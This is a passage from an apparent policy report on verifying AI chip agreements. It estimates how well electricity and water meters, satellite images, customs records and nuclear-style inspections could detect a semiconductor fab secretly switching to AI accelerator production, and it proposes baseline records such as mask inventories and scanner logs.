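Newer nodes require more of almost every resource. In 2020, imec estimated that making a 2 nm-class wafer takes 3.46 times as much electricity and 2.3 times as much ultrapure water as making a 28 nm wafer, and causes 2.5 times the greenhouse gas emissions. It calculated electricity use by multiplying each machine's average power by the time a wafer spends in it. The increase comes mainly from the larger number of process steps, and imec (2024) found that water use also rises with the number of steps.

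For absolute figures, the best public source is TSMC, which reports its use per mask layer, meaning one patterned layer on one wafer. In 2025 it used 34.7 kWh of electricity and 153.3 litres of water per layer. A 5 nm-class wafer has roughly 65 to 70 mask layers, which gives these estimates:

| Resource | Estimate for one 5 nm-class wafer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2,300–2,400 kWh | TSMC's average per layer |
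| Water from outside | 10,000–10,700 litres | TSMC's average per layer |
| Water, without new fabs | 8,000–8,600 litres | The same, leaving out fabs not yet in full production |
| Waste sent off site | 70–76 kg | TSMC's upper figure of 1.08 kg per layer in Taiwan |
| Electricity for EUV exposures | 77–83 kWh | 14–15 exposures at 5.5 kWh each, as explained below |

TSMC's averages cover all its nodes, so they can't show how a 5 nm wafer differs from a 3 nm one. In imec's 2024 figures, generating the electricity for one 3 nm wafer emits a little over 1,000 kg of carbon dioxide, assuming a power mix that emits 0.509 kg per kWh. That implies about 2,000 kWh per wafer, reasonably close to the figure from TSMC's data. imec's results come from a model, and Semiconductor Digest (2025) cautions that they depend on assumptions about yield, production volume and how heavily the machines are used.

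At 2,300 kWh per wafer, the line in the running example would use about 550 GWh a year, an average of 63 MW. TechInsights' *A Look Ahead to the Sustainability of 2nm Processes* models a 2 nm fab that uses over 400 GWh a year, so the estimate is at least the right order of magnitude. The line would draw about 7 million litres of water a day. The largest fabs can use up to 38 million, according to *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks.

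### Power and hydrogen in an EUV machine

ASML's *Reporting on sustainable long‑term value creation* gives the energy use of its NXE:3800E scanner as 5.5 kWh per wafer pass in 2025, down from 5.9 kWh the year before. One pass prints one layer on one wafer. An ASML executive quoted in Finviz's *ASML's Latest EUV Breakthrough Puts Would-Be Rivals Further Behind* said customers can process about 220 wafers an hour. At that rate and 5.5 kWh per pass, a machine would draw roughly 1.2 MW. imec estimated in 2020 that an EUV machine draws about ten times as much power as an immersion DUV scanner.

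An EUV scanner's electricity use therefore stands out on its own meter but not on the fab's main meter, because all the EUV exposures together account for only 3–4% of the electricity used to make a 5 nm wafer.

Hydrogen is a more specific sign. Tin from the EUV light source would soon cloud the mirror that collects the light, so a steady flow of low-pressure hydrogen reacts with the tin and carries it away as a gas. Reliable figures for the flow are hard to find. At an assumed 500 litres a minute per machine, five machines would use about 1.3 billion litres a year, or nearly 120 tonnes. Deliveries on that scale would be hard to explain at a fab declared to have no EUV machines, although fabs also use hydrogen to grow crystal layers and heat-treat wafers.

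Recycling could hide part of this flow, so inspectors should measure hydrogen use at the machine as well as hydrogen deliveries to the fab. Design & Reuse reports that imec, ASML and the vacuum equipment maker Edwards tested a system that purifies hydrogen from an EUV light source and feeds it back in. They reused more than 10 million litres, about two weeks' supply for one machine at the assumed flow.

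### Which materials point to a process

imec (2022) notes that both the number and the quantity of materials grow with every node. Few of them belong to one process alone. Fabs use sulphur hexafluoride and similar fluorinated gases for etching, and nitrogen trifluoride mainly to clean deposition chambers. Multi-patterning therefore increases the use of both.

| Material | What it points to | What else could explain it |
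|---|---|---|
| EUV photoresist | EUV production | Memory makers also use EUV |
| Large, steady hydrogen flow | EUV production | Crystal growth, heat treatment |
| Chemicals for very thin, even films | Multi-patterning by quadrupling | Flash, DRAM and newer transistors |
| Nitrogen trifluoride | More deposition | A new node, or more wafers |
| Fluorinated etch gases | More etching | Flash memory, or more wafers |
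| Cobalt in wastewater | Fine wiring or contacts | Any advanced logic chip |
| DUV photoresist, slurry, nitrogen, ultrapure water | Very little | Nearly all chips need them |

EUV photoresist is the best marker in the table, because a fab has no reason to buy production quantities of it without an EUV machine. A high ratio of film-forming chemicals to photoresist would be a useful sign of quadrupling. This ranking is an inference from how the processes work. No material in the table shows whether a fab is making accelerators or phone processors.

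### What each kind of switch changes

The effect on the meters depends on whether the owner changes the product, the node or the size of the fab.

Switching to a new product on the same node changes the electricity, water, gases and chemicals used per wafer very little, because the machines follow nearly the same recipes and the wafer has the same area. Life-cycle studies assume this. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (2025), a study of Google's AI chips, starts from imec's wafer data for each technology and then adjusts for die size and yield. *ForgetMeNot* (2025), which models the use of fluorinated compounds in etching, chamber cleaning and lithography, scales the number of steps with the node.

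Products on the same node differ in some ways. A designer may order an extra layer of wiring, or a dense pattern may need a higher dose of light. According to Semiconductor Digest, cutting the EUV dose by 10% saves about 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide per wafer. At the power mix imec assumed, that is less than 1 kWh of the more than 2,000 kWh used per wafer. Product changes are also routine. According to TSMC's *2024 Annual Report*, the company made 11,878 products with 288 process technologies in 2024, an average of 41 products per technology.

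Converting a line to another node changes the mix of materials it uses. A fab that moves from 7 nm to 5 nm with EUV needs more EUV photoresist and hydrogen, and less of the chemicals used in multi-patterning. Firrincielli (2023), also presenting imec's work, shows that lithography accounts for a larger share of emissions at 5 nm than at 28 nm, while the shares of other process areas shrink.

Total electricity use is a poor guide to this kind of conversion. imec compared EUV with quadruple patterning for a chip's finest wiring and found that they use the same amount of electricity if the EUV machine processes 110 wafers an hour. Current machines are faster, so a fab that replaced quadruple patterning with EUV might use slightly less. The change would be clearer at a fab declared as making 28 nm chips. If it secretly made a large share of its wafers on an advanced node, the extra steps would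 considerably raise its electricity and water use.

Added capacity is the easiest change to see, and it shows up before the first product is made. TSMC reports that a new packaging plant and several new fabs still qualifying their production accounted for about 20% of its tap water use in 2025. The fans, chillers and water systems have to run before engineers can test the machines. Inspectors would therefore see the new load some months before the fab reached full output, though they could not tell from the meters what it would make.

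### A test on the running example

Suppose inspectors have a model that predicts a fab's monthly electricity use from its declared wafer starts and the weather, with a typical error (one standard deviation) of 3%. Assume also that half of the electricity use is fixed, and that the fab makes the 4,400 accelerator wafers on top of the declared ones, spread evenly over a year. The extra wafers add 1.9% to the wafer starts.

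The size of the signal follows from a short formula:

signal = extra wafers × share of electricity that varies ÷ monthly variation

With these numbers, the signal in one month is 1.9% × 0.5 ÷ 3%, or about 0.3 standard deviations. Over twelve months the signal adds up to twelve times as much, while independent random errors partly cancel and grow only by the square root of twelve, or about 3.5, so the signal for the year is about 1.1 standard deviations.

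That is too weak for an alarm. If inspectors set the alarm at three standard deviations, they would have about a 3% chance of catching the owner in a given year. If they lowered the threshold until it falsely accused 5% of honest fabs each year, they would still miss the owner about 70% of the time.

The other rows in this table change one assumption each.

| Case | Extra electricity a month | Signal in one month | Signal over a year |
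|---|---|---|---|
| 4,400 extra wafers over a year | 0.95% | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 70% of electricity is fixed | 0.6% | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Monthly variation of only 1% | 0.95% | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| 20% yield, so 15,600 extra wafers | 3.3% | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| All 4,400 wafers in one month | 11% | 3.7 | – |
| Accelerators replace declared wafers | About 0% | About 0 | About 0 |

Running all the wafers in one month would raise wafer starts by 22%. If the fab also finished them within the month, the signal would be 3.7 standard deviations, enough for an alarm. But processing takes nine to fifteen weeks, so the extra electricity use would be spread over three or four months and the combined signal would fall to about two standard deviations. A line running at more than 82% of its capacity also has no room for 22% more wafers, so the owner would have to drop some of the declared ones.

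The owner's best option is to make accelerator wafers in place of declared phone wafers, which leaves almost no trace. Even if each accelerator wafer needed two more mask layers than a phone wafer, the fab's electricity use would rise by about 0.03%. That is a hundredth of the assumed monthly variation, and no realistic improvement to the model would make it detectable.

Counting blank wafers is a better test for added production, because a fab buys few wafers that it does not process. The owner would have to buy about 370 more a month or take them from the supply of test wafers, which engineers use to check the machines. Assuming the fab uses one test wafer for every five product wafers, it would need 4,000 test wafers a month, and the owner could hide the extra 370 by overstating that number by 9%. Inspectors could ask to see the used test wafers. Counting blank wafers would not reveal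 a switch in which the owner replaced declared wafers instead of adding to them, because the total would be right.

### Why the baseline moves

The 3% monthly variation is an assumption, and it could be optimistic, judging by TSMC's history. The wafer shipment figures come from TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* and, for 2022, from TSMC's account of that year. The electricity totals are the sum of the renewable and non-renewable power in its sustainability report.

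| Year | Wafers shipped (million) | Electricity (GWh) | kWh per mask layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 15.3 | 21,100 | 27.7 |
| 2023 | 12.0 | 23,200 | 40.5 |
| 2024 | 12.9 | 25,600 | 37.1 |

In 2023, TSMC's shipments fell by 22% but its electricity use rose by 10%, so an inspector who estimated production from electricity alone would have wrongly concluded that it had risen. TSMC had started volume production at 3 nm the year before and was building new capacity, which probably explains much of the difference. A company's total is also much harder to interpret than one fab's monthly reading.

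Efficiency improvements can change a fab's baseline electricity use by more than secret production does. TSMC says its 2025 energy-saving measures save about 900 GWh a year, or roughly 3% of its electricity use. Each mask layer made on its 3 nm process took a third less electricity in the second year of volume production than in the first. Letting backup scrubbers cool down when they were not needed saved 85 GWh without changing the number of wafers produced.

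Water use has the same problem, and recycling makes it worse. TSMC's fabs recycled 85% to 90% of their process water, on average, from 2021 to 2025. In a simple model, raising the rate from 88% to 90% would cut the fresh water needed by a sixth. TSMC also replaced 18% of its tap water in Taiwan with reclaimed water in 2025. Inspectors would have to meter every source and the recycling plant, because tap water use could fall while production rose.

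More ordinary causes include hot, humid months, which need more cooling, and maintenance, which takes machines out of use for days. Yield doesn't directly affect the electricity used per wafer, but it does change the electricity used per working chip. Inspectors should therefore compare meter readings with wafer starts, because if they used finished chips, the owner could blame any excess on poor yield.

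Many of these causes last longer than a month, which weakens the yearly test. If a quarter of the variance came from causes that persisted all year, the signal in the running example would drop from 1.1 standard deviations to about 0.6. Inspectors could correct for known changes, but they would need the owner's maintenance and energy-saving records, and the owner could exaggerate the savings to hide the extra wafers.

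### Meters on single machines

Putting meters on individual machines removes the noise from fans, chillers and the weather. An EUV scanner is the obvious place to start. At 220 wafers an hour, it spends about 16 seconds on each, so a fast meter might be able to count the passes from changes in power. The 4,400 extra wafers would add about 64,000 passes a year to the 3.5 million needed for the declared wafers.

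The count would have to be accurate to within about 1%, and the fab would need to explain repeated passes, because engineers sometimes strip the photoresist off a badly printed layer and print it again. If they did this for 2% of passes, an honest fab would have as many extra passes as the running example. An owner who replaced declared wafers, rather than adding to them, would have no extra passes.

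Machine baselines change too. TSMC (2025) describes a programme that cuts the instantaneous power of its EUV machines by 44% and their yearly energy use by about 8%, without reducing output. TSMC began introducing it in three fabs in September 2025 and planned to extend it to all its EUV machines by the end of that year. Tom's Hardware reports an overall cut of 24% in EUV power consumption. Any baseline from before such a change would be useless. However, the new settings might help inspectors, because if a machine saves power when no wafer is waiting, the difference between working and idling is easier to see on the meter.

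A scanner's log is better evidence than its power use, since the log normally records which mask the machine used on each wafer. Owners would probably object to sharing it, and inspectors would need to protect it from tampering. Inspectors could use power meters to check that the log is complete.

### What utility meters can confirm

Meters show large changes much better than small ones. Faster scanners could let an owner who declares 20,000 wafers a month make another 15,000 in secret. That would be 75% more wafers and, if half of the fab's electricity use is fixed regardless of output, about 37% more electricity. With a reliable baseline, the increase would be more than 12 standard deviations in a single month. If the owner had been cheating from the start, inspectors would have to compare the fab's electricity use with estimates for other fabs, which are much less precise.

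A shutdown would be even clearer. If no wafers moved and half of the fab's electricity use did not depend on output, consumption would fall by 50%, or nearly 17 standard deviations. Switching off the process machines would reduce it further. Barnett and colleagues rate the technological readiness of verifying a shutdown through electricity monitoring, satellite imagery and similar means as high, meaning that there are no technical hurdles. They give only a medium rating to inspections of working fabs, which would include checking that a fab makes only authorised designs.

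A secret restart would also be hard to hide. Even a small batch of wafers has to go through nearly every type of machine on the line, and engineers have to warm up, pump down and test each one first. If the fab had settled at half its former consumption and the owner restarted a tenth of the stopped load, the meter would show a 10% rise, more than three times the variation assumed for a working fab.

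An idle fab will still use some electricity if its owner wants to reopen it, because he will keep the clean-room air moving to protect the machines. Both sides would therefore need to watch the machines go off and then agree on an idle level. Inspectors would have to meter generators and fuel deliveries as well as the grid connection, and measure any other large consumer on the site separately. Otherwise, the owner could restart the line on his own power or pass off its electricity use as a neighbouring building's. Satellite images of the site's heat would give inspectors a check that does not depend on the owner's meters.

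## What can be seen from outside the site?

Satellite images and trade records can be collected without the fab owner's cooperation, and governments have long used both to check arms treaties. Wasil and colleagues list remote sensing first among ways to verify AI agreements. They say it could detect unauthorised chip manufacturing by its appearance and heat, but their supporting argument covers only data centres. We therefore infer what each sign would show about a fab from how chipmakers build them. The evidence on Chinese fabs comes from market analysts, journalists and US government documents.

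### What a fab looks like from above

A modern fab is a wide, almost windowless building, several storeys high because the clean room has fans above it and pumps below. Cooling towers, a substation, chemical tanks and a water treatment plant surround it. Many sites also have a tall column that separates nitrogen from air. A data centre needs the substation and the cooling but not the nitrogen column or the chemical tanks, which helps analysts tell the two apart. Factories for display panels and solar cells are harder to rule out because they have much of the same equipment.

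| Sign | Does it show a fab? | An advanced fab? | Accelerator production? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large new building | Possibly | No | No |
| Clean-room fans and utility blocks | Probably, though display plants have them too | No | No |
| Substation | Weak sign, many industries need one | Weak sign | No |
| Gas plant | Fairly good sign | Only a large hydrogen supply hints at EUV | No |
| Water treatment | Fairly good sign | No | No |
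| Roof heat | Only that the site is running | No | No |
| Delivery of large machines | Yes, if someone can identify them | Yes, for an EUV scanner in a logic fab | No |
| Bridge between buildings | No | Only if one building is known to be advanced | Only if it leads to a packaging line for accelerators |
| Customs records for machines and materials | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Customs records for HBM or interposers | No | No | Strong sign at a packaging plant |

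The building alone does not show which process node a factory uses. Nikkei Asia's *Inside Huawei's mission to boost China's tech prowess* reports that the Chinese chipmaker SiEn built two more plants in two years, was testing 14 nm production and hoped to reach 7 nm. A satellite could photograph the plants, but they would probably look much the same at either node.

Heat can show whether a site is operating. Almost all of a fab's electricity ends up as heat, so the line in the running example would give off about 63 MW, mostly through its cooling towers. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) mentions spotting warm buildings with infrared images or by looking for roofs where snow does not build up. Neither method would reveal a change of product, because that barely alters the fab's electricity use.

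At 1,000 W each, 100,000 finished accelerators would draw 100 MW, more than the fab that made them. Thermal images may therefore be more useful for finding where accelerators run than where they are made. However, Wasil and colleagues warn that an owner could split the computing among smaller sites, put it underground or pump the heat into a large body of water.

Large machines are visible only while they are outdoors. A satellite that passes over once a day could easily miss the trucks that deliver even a machine as large as an EUV scanner, and an image sharp enough to show a truck doesn't show what is in the crates.

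### The bridge between two SMIC fabs

The best-known claim about linked fabs is in SemiAnalysis's *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024). *Fab Whack-A-Mole* reported that a "wafer bridge" connects two SMIC buildings, with an automated overhead track that can carry wafers between them. One building makes advanced logic for AI chips and is on the US Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send it American machines. The other is said to run only older processes and can import any machine except a few types, such as EUV scanners.

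The bridge matters because wafers can cross it while the imported machines stay in the building that was allowed to buy them. The restricted building could send a wafer next door for any step that needs one of those machines, then take it back for the next step.

An overhead image can show a bridge and the buildings it joins, but not the track inside, the wafers on it or the process in either building. US government records document the legal status of the two buildings. SemiAnalysis infers that they share machines, but supports this with a rhetorical question rather than a document or a witness. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have publicly confirmed or corrected the claim.

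A bridge between buildings shows inspectors which ones to treat as one fab. If they counted the scanners in only one building, they could badly underestimate how many advanced wafers the site can make. A bridge does not prove cheating, because chipmakers often connect the buildings on a campus to share equipment.

Patel and colleagues also describe two pairs of neighbours in Shenzhen, using images from the satellite data company SkyWatch. Pengjin, a start-up that was not on the Entity List, was building a clean room across the street from PXW, an advanced logic maker that was on the list. Another company, Pensun, had a new fab beside a SMIC site, and only one of those two companies was on the list. The images can show how close the buildings are, but the links to Huawei come from a chart of company ownership that the analysts call incomplete. They offer no direct evidence that the neighbours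 share machines.

The US government later took a similar view of the wider network. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added more organisations to the Entity List and changed the entries of others, stating that all of them were involved in developing and producing advanced chips. This supports the general picture, but it is one government's judgement, not the result of an international inspection.

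SemiAnalysis and McGuire, in his testimony to Congress, both argue that listing companies one by one is too slow. SemiAnalysis recommends checking the map as well as the company register. An agreement on accelerators that defined a fab by its legal owner would have the same problem, because the owner could put the building next door in another company's name.

### Three new plants in Guanlan

In May 2025 the Financial Times published an investigation of three plants in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen. It compared satellite images from 2022 and April 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Building an 'AI Supply Chain' in Shenzhen with Equipment, Design, and Production*. heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* names Planet Labs as the source of the images. OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei’s advanced chip production line in China* says the other evidence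 came from people familiar with the matter and from reporters' visits near the sites.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Three large plants went up after 2022 | Satellite images |
| They share a distinctive style | Satellite images |
| Huawei is behind all three | People familiar with the matter, visits near the sites |
| Two belong to SiCarrier and SwaySure | Reported ownership |
| Huawei's own plant is for 7 nm-class phone processors and Ascend accelerators | The newspaper's reporting, not the images |
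| Huawei supports the other two companies with money, staff and technology | Industry experts; Huawei denies any link |

TecnoAndroid's *Huawei costruisce fabbriche segrete di chip per combattere le sanzioni statunitensi* includes Huawei's denial. Nikkei Asia's sources also attribute SwaySure's rapid progress to Huawei's support, so at least two news organisations have reported this link, both citing unnamed sources.

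If these accounts are right, three plants in the same style have different purposes. SwaySure makes memory, SiCarrier mainly makes chipmaking machines, and Huawei's plant is for logic chips. An analyst with only the images could not have said with any confidence which was which. Huawei's plant is meant to make both phone processors and accelerators, which inspectors in the running example would need to tell apart.

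News reports disagreed on whether Huawei's plant was running. heise online wrote that Huawei had reportedly put it into operation, while OODA Loop described a production line still being built. The images were better evidence of construction. TecnoAndroid reported that work began in 2022 and that the SiCarrier and SwaySure plants were finished in 2024, so an observer would have had about two years' warning.

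Later reports give more support to the claim that Huawei is building fabs than to the claim about what it makes there. In their 2025 report on Ascend production, Patel and colleagues also say that Huawei is building its own fabs. But in May 2026 The Next Web still named SMIC as the maker of the Ascend 910C, one of the chips that heise online had suggested the Guanlan plant might produce. No public teardown seems to have traced an accelerator die to Huawei's own plant.

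The share of SMIC's advanced wafers used for Ascend dies is just as hard to judge from outside, because the buildings would look the same whether it were zero or 100%. Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC's advanced lines can process 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, and that Ascend dies need at most 20,000 of them in their baseline scenario.

The first solid evidence that a Huawei phone used SMIC's 7 nm-class process came from the finished phone. IET's *New Huawei smartphone includes advanced China made chip surprising analysts* reports that TechInsights found this evidence in 2023 by examining the phone's processor.

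### What customs records add

Customs records can identify a machine that appears only as a crate in satellite images. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for regions that import far more than their declared facilities need. Their example is AI processors entering a region with few declared data centres, but the same comparison could work for fab machines and materials.

A rise in imports of chipmaking machines suggests more production capacity, but published trade statistics don't show which process node it is for, because the international customs category for these machines, 8486.20, includes equipment for both old and new kinds of chip. Individual customs declarations are more useful. An EUV scanner would stand out by its price alone, and photoresist and other materials can point to a process if the declaration names the exact product.

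Even a precise record may list the wrong user. According to zhangxinyue (2025), the US government added Jicun Semiconductor Technology and at least one other firm to the Entity List in September 2025 for acquiring equipment for two SMIC companies in Beijing. Both SMIC companies were already listed and would probably have been refused a licence. SemiAnalysis also warns that a buyer can have machines delivered to a warehouse and later move them into any fab.

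The import record also doesn't show what the machine makes. In *U.S. chipmaking gear helped make the advanced processor in Huawei's new premium smartphone*, Koc and Hawkins (2024) relied on people with knowledge of the matter to link American equipment at SMIC to a particular Huawei chip. An import record could have shown only that the equipment entered China.

Inspectors should therefore follow up customs records with visits. Wasil and colleagues cite the US government's Blue Lantern programme for defence exports, which checks some sales before granting a licence, before shipment and after delivery. SemiAnalysis wants similar checks on chipmaking machines to continue after installation, because a fab can easily change what it uses them for.

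Suppliers service their machines on site and, according to SemiAnalysis, also receive data from them remotely, so they may notice when a machine starts up or moves. SemiAnalysis adds that Chinese security laws forbid US companies to share this data with foreign parties. An agreement would need an exception for inspectors.

In the running example, the owner buys no new machines and uses nearly the same materials as before, so these records wouldn't help much, except with HBM. If the packager imports it, 800,000 stacks would have to cross a border. Trade statistics usually group them with other memory chips, so inspectors would need the individual declarations. HBM made in the same country would leave no customs record.

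### What nuclear inspectors learned from satellite images

Baker's review of nuclear arms control suggests that this kind of evidence has limits, describing satellite images as often suggestive but not decisive. A building may match a uranium enrichment plant in size, location, heat, security and installations and still have an innocent purpose.

By Baker's count, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities in four countries. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it learned of them mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, the UN Security Council gave it exceptional powers after the Gulf War. Baker found no investigation that began mainly because of the agency's ordinary procedures. Intelligence agencies do use satellite images, but they combine them with spying and trade monitoring.

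Images and trade records have helped check governments' explanations. Iran told the IAEA that nothing had happened at a suspected site during a certain period, but commercial satellite images contradicted this. Syria said it had bought large amounts of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiation rooms, but the shipping documents listed acid filtration as the purpose. Chip inspectors could check a factory owner's account in the same way. For example, if the owner called a new building a warehouse, cooling towers and gas tanks beside it would be hard to explain.

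Inspectors usually have to go inside a site to settle a case. The IAEA's basic agreements allow special inspections, but the agency rarely conducts them. Many countries have accepted an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit nearly any location, with some conditions, and wipe surfaces to check for traces of nuclear material.

Baker sees no obvious equivalent of this sampling for AI. Accelerator wafers leave no residue that would distinguish them from phone wafers made on the same line, so chip inspectors would have to find the wafers themselves. In the running example, roughly 770 to 1,300 wafers would be in production at any time. They would fill only 31 to 51 boxes, which staff could hide within a day, so the 24 hours' notice the IAEA often gives would be too long. A better model is the two hours' notice that countries with an Additional Protocol accept for some inspections at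 declared sites.

An agreement could also make the images more useful. Baker notes that nuclear treaties have banned deliberate concealment from satellites and limited the number and size of certain buildings. A chip agreement could ban covers over loading areas and require owners to announce new buildings and bridges in advance. Building an unannounced bridge would then violate the agreement, regardless of what the bridge carried.

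The IAEA already uses satellite images to plan its inspections, as Wasil and colleagues point out, and that is probably their best use for fabs too. A new production hall or a second substation would be a good reason for a visit. A new bridge from a phone-chip fab to a plant with CoWoS-type packaging would be a more urgent reason, because most phone chips don't need that packaging. But the switch in the running example needs no construction. The new masks would fit in an ordinary van, and they would need no delivery if the fab makes its own.

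## Which signs should inspectors record first and then watch?

A fab could switch to making AI accelerators indoors, on machines it already owns. To notice the change, inspectors need a baseline, which is a verified record of the site's layout, machines and normal operation to compare with later observations. Nuclear inspectors have worked this way for decades, and several proposals for AI agreements borrow their methods. The baseline, checking intervals and calculations below are inferences from nuclear practice and from how fabs work.

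### How nuclear inspectors check a plant's design

The IAEA's method is called design information verification. Inspectors compare the design information that a country has submitted with what they see on site, according to NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative. They want to confirm that the information is correct and complete and that nobody has misused the plant. In outline, the work has four parts:

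1. The country declares the plant's layout, capacity and main equipment, and describes how nuclear material moves through it. Since 1992, the agency's board has asked for preliminary information as soon as a country decides to build or modify a plant.
2. Inspectors draw up a list of essential equipment, the items that the plant needs to run as declared.
3. They make a first check against the drawings, ideally during construction, when pipes and hidden spaces are still visible.
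4. They return at intervals to confirm that the plant still matches the declaration.

At a 5 nm-class fab, the list of essential equipment would begin with the EUV scanners, because every wafer has to pass through them. It should also include any machine that writes masks, since a fab that makes its own masks can switch to another chip without a mask delivery. The overhead tracks that carry boxes of wafers should be listed too, because a new branch could let wafers bypass the inspectors.

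Layout reveals less about a fab than about a uranium enrichment plant. The order in which pipes connect an enrichment plant's centrifuges determines how far it enriches uranium, so rearranged pipes are suspicious. A fab routinely changes products without moving its machines, so its baseline has to cover masks, wafer flows and destinations as well as the layout.

### Baker's scheme and later proposals

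Baker also sketches a scheme for fabs, as an illustration and not as a policy recommendation. It covers three ways of making AI chips in secret:

| What the owner does | How inspectors would look for it |
|---|---|
| Makes more chips than he reports on declared machines | Instruments on the machines or their power systems, checks on purchases of materials, monitoring of the gates for chips going out |
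| Hides machines in a declared fab | Searches for undeclared machines, design information verification to find secret rooms, checks on purchases, monitoring of the gates for machines coming in |
| Builds a secret fab | Satellites and other intelligence, suppliers' sales records, inspections of suspicious sites |

This scheme is better at detecting extra chips than at detecting a switch to a different product, because instruments that only count wafers do not show which chips are on them. Monitoring the gates would help only if inspectors could recognise what was in the boxes.

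Baker judges that some layers of his scheme could detect each attempted violation at least 90% of the time. For secret chips, this figure applies to a combination of layers: instruments on the machines, methods for finding hidden machines, inspections for missing chips, and a waiting period before anyone destroys old chips. The figure covers large numbers of AI chips reaching undeclared sites but does not cover a change of product.

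The estimate is based partly on the good record of similar nuclear methods, but Baker found no case in which a country tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a plant under standard IAEA safeguards. Iraq planned to do so but gave up after bombing destroyed other equipment it needed. The record suggests inspections deter cheating, but it can't show how often they would catch it.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate the feasibility of inspecting and continuously monitoring fabs as "high", meaning they know of no major technological hurdles. They think it would take less than a year to set up, assuming political will comparable to the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, but they have low confidence in most of their estimates. They rate tracking raw materials and components as only "medium", because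 it is unclear whether the materials are specific enough to AI. Neither these ratings nor Baker's 90% comes from a field test.

In the more recent *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose monitoring every plant that makes or could make AI chips, from the logic and memory fabs to final assembly. Production would stop where monitoring is not feasible. They also leave the inspectors' methods open, to be set out in a future annex.

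Under one clause in this draft, monitoring ends when an owner converts a monitored plant to another purpose under supervision. This could create a gap, because an owner who converts a 5 nm-class line from accelerators to phone chips can convert it back by changing the masks. The words "could make" might keep such a line under monitoring, depending on how negotiators define them. It would be safer to continue monitoring until the line can no longer print advanced chips.

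Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI counterparts to 24 of the agency's tools. The most useful tool for a fab is probably the physical inventory listing, in which a nuclear plant reports the type, quantity, form and location of all its material, and any changes since the last report. Krawec thinks a similar list of data-centre hardware is sound in principle but would be hard to introduce soon, because no international body has the power to demand it. A list of masks and wafers would face the same obstacle.

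### What to record first

Inspectors should first record whatever the owner could hide or use up before they return. On the first day, they should count the masks, the finished dies in storage and any HBM on the site or at its packager. If the owner hides dies before this count, later counts will not show that they are missing. The machine list can wait a few days, because a scanner is much harder to move than a box of wafers.

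Inspectors next observe several months of normal operation to learn how often new masks arrive, where wafers go and how many the fab scraps. If the owner is already making accelerators when the inspectors arrive, that production would become part of the baseline. Inspectors should therefore examine random wafers from the first week, as well as recording what the owner declares.

The intervals in this table are judgements. Wafers take nine to fifteen weeks to finish, so monthly checks would give inspectors at least two chances before the first accelerator die was complete.

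| Sign | Baseline record | Checking interval | Switch it can detect | Common innocent cause | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout and machines | Floor plan, model and serial number of each essential machine | Yearly, and after each announced change | Added capacity, new node | Repairs and upgrades | A walk through the clean room |
| Machine exposure counts | Passes per scanner and per mask | Continuous recording, monthly review | Extra wafers, or a new product if the count is per mask | Reprinted layers, test wafers | Scanner logs without process settings |
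| Service logs | The supplier's list of machines, upgrades and visits | After each service, about every six months | Moved machines, hidden capacity | Faults, routine upgrades | The supplier's records |
| Mask inventory | Each mask set with its declared product and die size | Every arrival, plus full counts at random times | New product, before any die is finished | New or corrected phone chips | Mask store, coarse images of masks |
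| Wafer lots | Product and location of each lot, die size on a sample | About ten random wafers a month | New product, whether added or swapped in | Prototypes | A view of the wafer's surface |
| Packaging shipments | Usual packagers and the services they provide | Every shipment | Accelerator dies on their way to packaging | Server or router chips | Fab gate, packager's receipts |
| HBM | Stock and serial numbers at the packager | Monthly | Assembly of accelerators | Declared accelerators, router chips | Packager's store, suppliers' sales lists |

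Masks would give the earliest warning and wafers the clearest evidence of what the fab is making, so inspectors should spend most of their time on these. Packaging shipments and HBM come next. Both appear later, but they depend on records that other companies keep. Site-wide meters come last, because their readings would barely change.

Taking inventory of the masks is a big job. If a line makes 40 products and each needs 65 to 70 masks, the fab stores at least 2,600 of them. But inspectors would only need to see the size of the dies, not study the circuits. The lanes between dies are typically less than 0.1 mm wide on the wafer and four times as wide on the mask, so a photograph with a resolution of 0.1 mm would show how large the dies are without showing the transistors.

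### Machine logs and seals

The number of passes for each mask in a scanner's log could reveal a swap, although the total number of passes would not. In the running example, each mask in the accelerator set would print about 4,400 wafers a year, and none of those masks would belong to a declared product.

The owner could disguise accelerator production by giving an accelerator mask the identification number of a phone mask. To detect this, inspectors could pick a random wafer, read the number engraved near its edge and look up its masks in the log. If the log listed phone-chip masks but the wafer carried 800 mm² dies, a record would have to be false.

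The owner must also not be able to rewrite the log after learning which wafer the inspectors have chosen. Each evening, the owner could give inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of every log entry, which is a short code calculated from the entry that changes if the entry changes. This would not reveal the entries. If inspectors later asked to see one, they could use its fingerprint to confirm that it was the original. They would still need to look at the wafer, because the fingerprint would not prove that the entry was true when the scanner wrote it.

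Service logs are valuable because the fab's owner does not write them. An ASML engineer could read a scanner's lifetime counter twice a year and give inspectors a total that had not passed through the fab's software. The engineer would also know about upgrades that let the scanner print more wafers an hour.

Nuclear inspectors use seals and cameras to limit how often they have to verify the accounts and to confirm that material follows its planned route, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. A seal shows that someone has opened a container but doesn't prevent it. Scher and colleagues cite figures showing that the IAEA uses over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals.

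In a fab, inspectors could seal stored dies, retired masks, idle scanners and unused doors. They could not seal masks in daily use, because these move constantly between the store and the scanners. For those masks, a camera at the door of the store would be more practical.

### Monitoring the gates

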